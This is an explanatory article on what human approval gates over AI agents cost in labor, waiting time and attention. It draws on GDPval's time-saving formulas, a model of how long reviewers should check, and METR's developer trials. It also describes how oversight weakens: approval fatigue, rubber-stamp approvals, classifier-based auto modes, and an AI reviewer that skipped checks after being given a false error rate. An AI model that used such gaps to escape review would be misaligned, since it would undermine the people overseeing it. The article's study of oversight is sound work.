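# The cost of human oversight in approval-gated AI: labor, waiting time and attention

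## Approval gates and what their cost is compared with

An approval gate is a point where an AI system stops until a person accepts or rejects an action, a plan or a finished piece of work. A coding assistant may stop before it deletes a file, and a program that drafts insurance decisions may hold each draft until a clerk signs it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight, including the power to override or disregard a system's output, as a main way of reducing risk.

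Every approval gate also requires someone to read and think while the work waits. There is no settled way to count this labor and delay, and the result depends a good deal on what the gated system is compared with.

### Bounded designs

Most of the argument concerns agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent that runs on a language model by its loop, in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts through software tools, observes the outcome, and repeats these steps. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

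A bounded design limits how freely an AI system can act. Either the developers fix the sequence of steps in advance, or the system only produces output (an answer, a draft, a recommendation) that a person must then use or approve. The opposite is an agent that pursues a goal by itself, and many systems fall in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, includes a five-level scale that runs from AI as a tool, where the person controls the task and hands over only its dull parts, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to the fully autonomous agent. The compendium also distinguishes autonomy (how far a system acts without its user) from capability (how well it performs on tests). A bounded design can therefore use the strongest model available.

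How much an agent can do without approval is often a setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where scientists run computing workflows with the help of coding agents, and it has three such settings. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's own project but needs approval to change anything outside it or to submit a workflow. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. Reading logs and documentation never needs approval. Because the same system can run with or without the gate, one can in principle measure how much labor, waiting time and attention the gate adds.

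### Where gates sit

Developers can put an approval gate on each action, on the plan, or on the finished result. A gate on each action can catch a harmful command before it runs, but it stops the work for every command. A gate on the plan stops the work once, early, while changing direction still takes little effort. A gate on the result also stops the work once, but the person then has to read the whole output and deal with any side effects the run has already had.

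In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) include gates in the software's design as checkpoints where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input, so the pause does not depend on the agent choosing to stop. Another common pattern, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), is the escalation trigger. The agent runs freely until it meets sensitive data, an irreversible step or a low confidence score, then stops for a person.

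People behave differently at different gates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of requests for a single permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most single commands are harmless, which must explain part of the difference. Anthropic also takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and in August 2026 it dropped the per-action gate as the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. An automated classifier now screens each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval resumes.

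People are still part of the process. At Adobe and at the self-driving company Nuro, two of the customers Anthropic cites, the agent runs in auto mode and engineers review the finished code rather than individual actions.

If approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy than the policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats this as one of the hardest problems to evaluate. The evidence it recommends includes how long reviewers spend on an approval and how often they edit or reject what they see.

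### How common gates are

The best survey so far is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They interviewed the teams behind 20 working systems and surveyed 306 practitioners, then kept the 86 answers about systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. In 74%, people check the output for correctness. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore without constraint, inside a sealed test environment.

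Every survey question was optional, so the 68% rests on 60 answers and the 74% on 31. The step count covers any human intervention, not only formal approvals. The 74% comes from a question that allowed several answers (52% also used a second model as a judge). It includes checking during development as well as checking of live work, so it is not the share of systems with a gate in daily operation. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

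Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actions instead of systems. Researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% had at least one safeguard. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), as one would expect if approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply. The true share with human involvement may be higher because the researchers could not see review that happens later, outside the software, but "in some way" is a loose standard.

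Both studies predate the change of default in Claude Code, and the trend was already towards looser gates. In the same Anthropic data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The engineers and managers interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human approval is the current default, and many expected a move to supervision from a distance as confidence grows. An exception was a defense surveillance project, where national law requires a human to be accountable for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes.

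### The dispute over the price

Whether gates survive this trend depends partly on what they cost, and writers disagree about the outcome. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen expects gated systems to lose because people are the slowest step in an automated process. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading algorithm's delay, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the rest becomes, and competitors who remove the overseer will win. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, grants the point for financial trading and missile guidance, where speed decides the outcome. Strategic decisions, in Drexler's view, are less urgent and have more at stake. A system that can make excellent decisions can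 also suggest excellent options, and the people who choose among them can keep their authority "without necessarily sacrificing competitiveness". In engineering design, Drexler even counts oversight as a source of value, since finding out what people want is part of the work. Much of the disagreement is about how much other work resembles financial trading, which measurement can help answer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a middle position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that a person who must approve every action either starts approving without checking or gets "outcompeted by a less safe solution". But they regard approval of everything as an extreme form of oversight, with auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs as cheaper alternatives, and they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. *Builder,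 Defender, Breaker* (2026) presents a newer version of the pessimistic view. It argues that when software repairs a security flaw in seconds, a human approval step is a bottleneck, and that its owners will remove it for that reason.

### Four costs

Labor is the easiest cost to see. Touch time is the minutes a person actively spends specifying a task and reading, checking and repairing the work. Multiplying touch time by the wage gives a labor cost, although the wage can understate the value of an expert's time when the expert has none to spare.

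Waiting adds to elapsed time, the clock time from the start of a task to its usable result. A draft that needs six minutes of checking but sits on a desk overnight has a touch time of six minutes and an elapsed time of perhaps sixteen hours. Per-action gates cause a different kind of waiting, because the user has to stay within reach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* criticizes the old default because users could not start a large task and walk away.

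Switching cost is the time and accuracy a person loses by leaving one task for another and then returning. It can be large even when each approval takes seconds. Anthropic says permission prompts required dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

Fatigue is harder to count as a cost. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one prompt after another stop checking closely what they approve. A tired reviewer may well work faster, which makes labor look cheaper but lets more mistakes through. Somebody has to deal with these escaped errors later, and an account that counts only review time leaves out that cost.

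### Unaided or ungated

People often quote a figure for the cost or benefit of a gated system without saying what they are comparing it with. The comparison could be with a person doing the same task unaided or with the same model running without the gate. The cost gap is how much more a gated system costs, or how much longer it takes, than the same model without the gate.

Business users mostly compare agents with unaided human work. Practitioners interviewed by Pan and colleagues reported that even agents that take minutes to respond are ten times as fast as people. That figure covers only the agent's response time, so any time a person spends checking the output has to be added. Only 39% of the surveyed systems had been compared with ordinary software or human work, and 26% of respondents saw no meaningful baseline to use.

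Fewer figures compare approval gates with having no gate. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (finished code changes submitted for review). This is close to a measure of the output lost to approving each action, but users chose their own mode, and more productive programmers may have been quicker to choose auto mode. The figure also doesn't capture the full burden of human review, since someone may still read the finished code.

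A gated system can beat unaided work easily and lose badly to its ungated twin, with no contradiction between the two results.

### The claims office

An imaginary insurance claims office illustrates the difference. An AI system drafts decisions on claims, and one reviewer checks every draft before it takes effect. The office's numbers are assumptions, kept fixed so that different ways of counting can be applied to the same facts.

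| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Drafts | 9 an hour for 8 hours, 72 a day |
| One run of the AI system | 2 minutes, $0.50 |
| Reviewer's pay | $60 an hour, $1 a minute |
| Review | 6 minutes a draft |
| The same decision by an unaided person | 60 minutes |
| Wrong drafts | 2% |
| Errors an alert reviewer catches | 60% |
| Cost of an escaped error | $1,000 |

Suppose the reviewer picks up a draft the moment it is ready. The decision then takes 8 minutes, 2 for the run and 6 for the review. That is seven and a half times as fast as an unaided person, who would need 60 minutes, but four times as slow as the ungated system, which would need 2. The gated office uses 54 fewer minutes of touch time per decision than the unaided person and 6 more than the ungated system.

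Comparing minutes leaves out errors. At a 2% error rate, the system produces about 1.4 wrong drafts a day. All of them take effect if there is no gate, but an alert reviewer reduces that to 40%, or a little more than one every two days. The table gives no error rate for unaided work, so the comparison with unaided work can only cover time and wages.

One of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model gives each output a confidence score, and experts check the doubtful outputs and a random sample of the rest. The team learns of other mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval.

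## Labor cost: the minutes a person spends on each task

The labor cost of a gated task is the person's touch time multiplied by what a minute of that time costs the employer:

labor cost = (minutes specifying + minutes checking + minutes repairing) × full cost per minute

The full cost of a minute includes benefits, equipment and supervision as well as pay.

Accountants call this approach time-driven activity-based costing. Ordinary activity-based costing assigns a company's overheads to the orders and customers that cause the work, based on surveys of how employees divide their time. In *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, Kaplan and Anderson (2004) object that the surveys are expensive, the answers subjective and the results hard to keep up to date. Their method needs only two estimates, the cost of supplying a unit of capacity and the time one transaction takes. Where some transactions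 take longer than others, a "time equation" adds the extra minutes. For example, it might add a few minutes for a claim with a disputed medical report.

In the claims office, a gated decision costs $6.50, made up of $0.50 for the run and $6 for the review. An ungated decision costs $0.50, and an unaided one costs $60. The gated system is 13 times as expensive as the ungated one, but it still saves 89% of the unaided cost, compared with 99% for the ungated system.

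Kaplan and Anderson's method also separates out the time that the office pays for but does not use. The 72 drafts take 432 of the reviewer's 480 minutes, so the method assigns $432 to the drafts and $48 to unused capacity. If the office spread the whole day's pay over the drafts, each review would appear to cost $6.67, and more on a quiet day, even though no draft took longer to check.

### GDPval's formulas

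The minutes in the claims office example are invented. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, is a good place to start for real tasks. It uses tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the models' work with the human expert's, without labels showing which was which. For 220 of the tasks, the paper also uses four inputs to estimate how much time and money a model could save an expert who checks its output.

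| Input | Value for GPT-5 | How the team obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| H, time for an expert to do the task | 404 minutes | Experts reported their own times, and others in the occupation checked them |
| R, time to review one output | 109 minutes | Software recorded how long graders took the first time they assessed a task |
| M, time for the model to produce it | about 4.5 minutes | Average of three runs |
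| w, the model's win rate | 39% | Graders' comparisons with the expert's work |

Dividing 404 by 4.5 gives a speedup of 90. This figure compares an ungated system with an unaided person and counts every output as usable without anyone reading it.

The next calculation adds a reviewer. The expert gets one output from the model, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the output is not good enough:

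expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The speedup is now 404 / 360, or 1.12. About 246 of the 360 minutes go on redoing the work that failed.

An expert could also ask the model to try again. If each output has a 39% chance of being good enough, the expert needs 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, outputs on average. Each takes 113.5 minutes to produce and review, so the expected time is 291 minutes and the speedup is 1.39. This assumes the expert never gives up. An expert who does the task by hand after two failures needs about 333 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.21.

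Under either policy, the model saves time only if its win rate exceeds (M + R) / H, which is about 28%. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it would have taken longer than working unaided. The dollar results follow the same pattern. An expert's work costs $361 on average and a review costs $86. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody checks its work, 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

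### What the formulas leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the time normally spent reviewing a human expert's work and the chance that this work is also unsatisfactory. Both omissions make the model look worse than it should. They also think repeated tries would go better than the formula assumes, because the expert would improve the prompt and review faster. However, they acknowledge that the formulas also ignore the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the model look better than it should. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The wages are national medians for each occupation, which probably understate what experts this experienced would cost.

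The formulas also leave out the time spent specifying the task. GDPval's prompts come with full instructions and reference files that someone had to prepare. GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to an average of 42% of their original length, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. An employer would have to pay for those instructions or accept a lower win rate.

The speedup estimate also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task time, but the models failed more often on longer tasks. The tasks that have to be redone therefore take longer than 404 minutes on average, and the true speedup from one try is probably below 1.12. The estimate for repeated tries is further off, since an expert who keeps asking for a new output on a task the model cannot do will never finish.

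Assuming that a failed output needs a complete redo has the opposite effect. GPT-5's losing outputs were most often rated "acceptable but subpar", so a person could have used many of them as they were or after a short repair.

### Newer models and the ceiling

Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports a GDPval score of 70.9% for that model, and Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster, also titled *GDPval*, puts the best model at roughly 74%. Both figures count ties as well as wins. The 39% in the formula seems to include ties too. The *GDPval* paper describes the win rate as the share of outputs that graders rated better than the expert's, but OpenAI later listed GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins or ties. Including ties suits the formula, since an output as good as the expert's does not need redoing. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes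 that the public leaderboard reports the two measures separately, so anyone who puts a new score into the formula should check which measure it is.

The table below keeps GPT-5's 4.5 minutes of running time and the 109 minutes of review, and changes only the win rate.

| Win rate | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 1.75 | 2.52 |
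| 74% (best model on the 2026 poster) | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| 85% (hypothetical) | 2.32 | 3.03 |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 3.56 | 3.56 |

More recent results are harder to use. According to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on its own version of GDPval, but it reports the results in Elo points, which rate models relative to one another and cannot be used as a win rate against human experts.

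The last row of the table gives the maximum speedup. Even if every output were good enough, the expert would still need 113.5 minutes to obtain and review it, so the speedup could not exceed 404 / 113.5, or 3.56. A model that answered instantly would raise this limit only to 3.7. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole job. Lijo also uses the limit to bound GDPval's result for GPT-5. If repairing a failed output takes anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the whole task, the speedup from one try lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

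The ceiling depends on the 109 minutes that graders took to compare and rank at least two pieces of work and write down their reasons. A manager who checks one familiar kind of document might be much quicker, and a 30-minute review would raise the ceiling to nearly 12. The 404-minute figure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, which would put the ceiling at about 5.

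### Saving time by not checking

GDPval's formulas assume that the expert recognizes every output that is not good enough. Real reviewers miss some, and they can easily save time by looking less closely.

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. The careful analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The hasty analyst reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. The hasty analyst saves 28 more minutes, but the brief still contains two wrong figures that somebody will have to deal with.

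Lijo therefore wants studies to report time saved together with the change in escaped errors. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra escaped errors per task gives the break-even defect cost, which is how long an escaped error can take to deal with before the tool stops being worth using. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The break-even defect cost is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to judge treatments.

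Lijo applies the idea to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo, and few wrong answers given to a client can be undone that quickly.

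The same division works for an approval gate. An alert reviewer at the claims office catches 60% of the 2% of drafts that are wrong, so removing the gate would save 6 minutes a draft and let through 1.2 more errors per hundred drafts. The gate therefore uses 500 minutes of labor, or $500, for each error it catches, and breaks even if an error costs that much. Errors there cost $1,000 each, so the gate is worth its labor as long as the reviewer stays alert.

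### How long to check

Lijo also works out how long a careful reviewer should check. In this model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If an error is there, V minutes of checking will find it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each further minute finds less than the one before. An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes, often of somebody else's time. The reviewer should go on until another minute of checking prevents less than a minute of later work. That happens at

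V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking is not worth the time at all.

Above the threshold, the share of drafts that go out with an error is always q†, whatever the AI system's accuracy, because the reviewer's stopping point depends on how hard errors are to find and how much they cost. A more accurate system starts closer to that point, so the reviewer reaches it sooner. Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so improving accuracy from 90% to 99% saves as many minutes as improving it from 99% to 99.9%, provided that checking is still worthwhile.

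In the claims office, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in 6 minutes has a κ of about 6.5 minutes. An escaped error costs $1,000, or 1,000 minutes of the reviewer's time. If we ignore repair time, the threshold is 6.5/1,000, or about 0.65%.

| Wrong drafts | Best checking time | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.3 minutes | 0.65% |
| 1% | 2.8 minutes | 0.65% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

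Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% saves 4.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors escape. Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If κ were half as long, the best checking time at a 2% error rate would be 5.9 minutes, and 0.33% of drafts would go out wrong.

The model also estimates the time lost when a reviewer misjudges the system's error rate. With κ at 5 minutes and a true error rate well above the threshold, a reviewer who believes the system makes a tenth of its actual errors saves about 12 minutes of their own time per task, but everyone together loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times worse than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

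### Where the model is weak

The constant rate of escaped errors depends on the exact shape of the detection curve and on the reviewer reading to the end. When Lijo tried two other shapes, the rate drifted as the AI system's error rate changed. If the reviewer stops at the first error, slightly more errors escape as the system improves. With Lijo's illustrative values, 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the system errs 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. But whatever the shape of the curve, a reviewer who trusts the system too much never checks longer or lets fewer errors through than one who judges it correctly.

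Lijo allows only one important error per draft, assumes that repairs are always sound, and leaves out false alarms. A more serious assumption is that the reviewer considers the whole cost of an escaped error, when much of it usually falls on somebody else. In the claims office, a reviewer who considered only half of the $1,000 cost would check for 2.8 minutes instead of 7.3, and twice as many errors would escape.

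*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. Workers decide whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result based on their own rewards and effort, while the employer has different stakes in the outcome. Workers who are poor at checking may then delegate more than the employer wants, even if they are rational and well informed. A small difference in skill can determine whether a worker checks at all. Better AI can even make some workers' output worse because they stop checking, whereas in Lijo's model a careful reviewer's output stays the same or improves.

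### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs with nine figures each, taken from company filings published after the models' training. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. The reviewer could look up one line of a financial statement at a time and was prompted to count 3 minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each error that escaped. Checking the whole brief took nine lookups, counted as 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

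When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% or more, all of them did. The experiment therefore supports the formula's prediction that checking increases with the error rate, but not its prediction that the increase is gradual. At rates of 10% or more, reviews caught every error, because nine lookups always found the planted figure. This leaves untested the claim that better AI does not make the final work more accurate.

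The results on trust were clearer. In one set of 40 drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure, but the reviewer's prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. None did when the prompt gave the true rate. By the prompt's time estimates, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused a later loss of 135 minutes. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

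Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long, and the review corrected nothing. But Lijo could know that Haiku's briefs had no such errors only by checking them. To be 95% confident before removing a gate that a system's error rate is below q†, someone has to check about 3 / q† drafts of that kind and find no errors. For the claims office, that means roughly 460 drafts, or more than six days of work.

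The experiment covered only 540 sessions and used a single reviewer model whose instructions stated its costs. A human reviewer who gets bored or wants to go home may behave quite differently.

### How the display changes review time

In Lijo's model, anything that makes errors easier to find should both save time and improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft Research, tested how much the display matters. Its three user studies each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that browses the web for its user and keeps a trace, a log of its steps with screenshots.

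In the opening study, participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of the participants in those cases noticed.

The team then tried three summaries of a finished task and asked participants whether the agent's answer was right. The summaries were a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People took about 6.5 minutes with either the flowchart or the linked text, and were right 57% of the time with the flowchart and 63% with the text. With the checklist, they took 8.7 minutes and were right 77% of the time. At the claims office's rate, the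 checklist would add $2.20 to each review. However, each summary came with different tasks, and the times include participants thinking aloud, so the summaries may not account for all of the difference.

In the last study, which was better controlled, twelve new participants judged some answers with the ordinary trace and others with a checklist that linked each requirement to the relevant step.

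| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Time when the participant correctly spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when the participant missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner with the checklist, although with so few participants the true effect could be zero. Accuracy hardly changed. The clearest change was in people who missed an error, who were more confident in their wrong judgment, perhaps because the screen showed a row of green check marks, some of them wrong. The checklist may have made errors easier to find and also made people trust the agent more, which have opposite effects on the number of escaped errors in Lijo's model.

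The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer, which probably narrowed the differences in time. Even so, 41 seconds is 15% of the time it took to find an error with the ordinary trace. Review time therefore depends on the display as well as the task, so a figure measured with one display can't be assumed to hold for a product that presents its work differently.

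### A consultancy's estimate

Figures for whole businesses are much rougher. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer service task in a bank. Language model fees account for another 20 to 25%. These shares exclude the fixed costs of infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. For agents that sign up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs.

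This estimate comes from a consultancy's own analysis and work with clients. The article's text omits the minutes per review and the hourly rates behind it, so outsiders cannot check it with the method used here. The figure is at least plausible. If the claims office reviewed one draft in five, labor would average $1.20 a draft against $0.50 for the AI system, making labor 71% of the total. With every draft reviewed, labor's share is 92%.

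A high labor share does not show that oversight is expensive. If the price of a run in the claims office fell from $0.50 to $0.10, the labor share would rise from 92% to 98%, even though each decision cost less and the reviewer's work had not changed. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people provide oversight, and the total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

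## How review minutes are measured

Every labor figure depends on how many minutes a review takes. GDPval's 109 minutes came from software that timed graders, while the claims office's 6 minutes are an assumption. A company can find out how long its own reviewers take by asking them, watching them, or reading their software's logs. These three methods can give quite different answers for the same work.

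| Instrument | What it records | What it misses | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Minutes, or savings, as people remember or estimate them | Time they did not notice passing | Overstates the time AI saves; minutes noted task by task are more reliable |
| Direct observation (an observer with a stopwatch, or a labeled screen recording) | What a person visibly does, moment by moment | Thought, and anything away from the desk or screen | Makes work look steadier than it is, because people know that someone is watching |
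| Software log | Times of clicks, messages and opened files | Reading without clicks, paper documents, conversations | Too low if the clock stops quickly when the user is still; too high if it keeps running |

### METR's 2025 trial

Few studies have used two of these instruments on the same work. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, knows of only one study, its own, that compared people's estimates of AI's effect with an experimental measurement of the same people (METR, 2026). In that study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do ordinary work on large open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average.

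Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were strong models at the time. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Tasks took two hours on average.

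| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but by this measure AI had raised it to 119.

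The measured figure also came from the developers, who wrote down how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these notes against the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks where they could compare the two, AI slowed the work by 24% according to the notes and 25% according to the recordings, so the developers were good at tracking the time they had spent. They also had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, and the reverse, which they never saw.

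Part of the mistake may have happened because easier work feels faster. Some developers said AI made the work less effortful, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. Memory could also have contributed, because the exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task.

The developers counted only active time. Someone who waited three days for a colleague's review and then spent 20 minutes on changes was to record 20 minutes. The recorded time is therefore close to touch time, although it includes short waits for the AI tool. Fixing the task list before the coin flip also stopped developers from seeming more productive by splitting one task into several. Counts of pull requests, like those behind the 25% gain that Anthropic reports for auto mode, can be inflated by such splitting.

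The trial compared AI-assisted work with unaided work, so it does not measure the cost gap. It tested tools from the first half of 2025 on mature code that the developers knew very well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

### What the recordings showed

To find out how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of the hours worked, in steps of roughly ten seconds. The labels covered 27 activities. The team then dropped recordings that were faulty, showed a developer breaking the rules, or differed by more than 20% from the developer's own notes. That left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

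On the 44 of these tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, that would be about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 of waiting. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with working without AI, they spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle and smaller shares writing code and searching for information.

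The 9% probably understates review time, because running tests on the AI's code was labeled as testing, and a pause to consider whether the code was right could be labeled as thinking. In the exit survey, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI code they used, and most said they often made major changes to it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to get a usable answer before discarding the code and starting again by hand.

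The sample also leaned towards short tasks because labeling is slow and the team began with the shortest recordings. Many developers did not record small changes they made after a colleague's review. Labelers also had to guess what a still screen meant. They had separate labels for thinking, doing something unrelated and being away, but these can look much the same on a recording.

### Three averages from one set of minutes

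A study can count every minute correctly and still support different main results, depending on how the data are summarized. Lijo reran METR's published data and reproduced the 19% figure exactly, then summarized the same 246 tasks in other ways.

| Summary | Adjusted for how long developers expected tasks to take | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% more time | 23% more time |
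| Ratio of average times | 24% more time | 34% more time |

The geometric mean ratio describes the proportional change on a typical task, and every task counts equally. The ratio of average times compares total hours, so long tasks count for more, and it is the more relevant measure for an employer who pays by the hour. Suppose two tasks take 10 and 100 minutes by hand, and 20 and 80 with AI. The first took twice as long with AI and the second took four-fifths as long, so the geometric mean ratio is √(2 × 0.8), or 1.26, which suggests that AI made the work 26% slower. But total time fell from 110 minutes to 100, a 9% drop.

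The adjustment corrects for a chance imbalance in the random assignment of tasks. Developers had expected the tasks with AI allowed to take 116 minutes by hand on average, against 106 for the rest. METR also reported the unadjusted 34%, and Lijo considers METR's choice of the 19% figure defensible.

With only 16 developers, the uncertainty also depends on the statistical method. Lijo's method, which is meant for small groups, gives an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which narrowly includes zero. How often AI helped is even less certain. Each task was done once, either with AI or without, so the other outcome is unknown. AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

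Detecting smaller effects requires much larger studies. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% change in time would take about 1,350 tasks at the same level of noise. A company that times a few dozen tasks with and without an approval gate will probably learn very little about how much time the gate adds, unless it adds a lot.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR announced that the data did not reliably show the effect of AI (METR, 2026).

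| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, but METR's main worry was that developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that could take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

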